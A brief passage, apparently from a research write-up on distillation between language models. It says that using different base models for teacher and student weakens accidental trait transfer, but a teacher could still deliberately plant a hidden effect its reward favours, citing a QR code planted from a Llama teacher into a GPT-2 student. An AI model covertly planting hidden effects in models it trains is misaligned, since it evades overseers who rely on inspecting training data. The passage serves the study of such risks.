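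Results for Pythia and OLMo suggest that using different base models for the teacher and student should weaken accidental transfer. But it would not stop a teacher from planting a hidden effect that its reward favours. Thrush and colleagues planted the QR code using a Llama teacher and a GPT-2 student.
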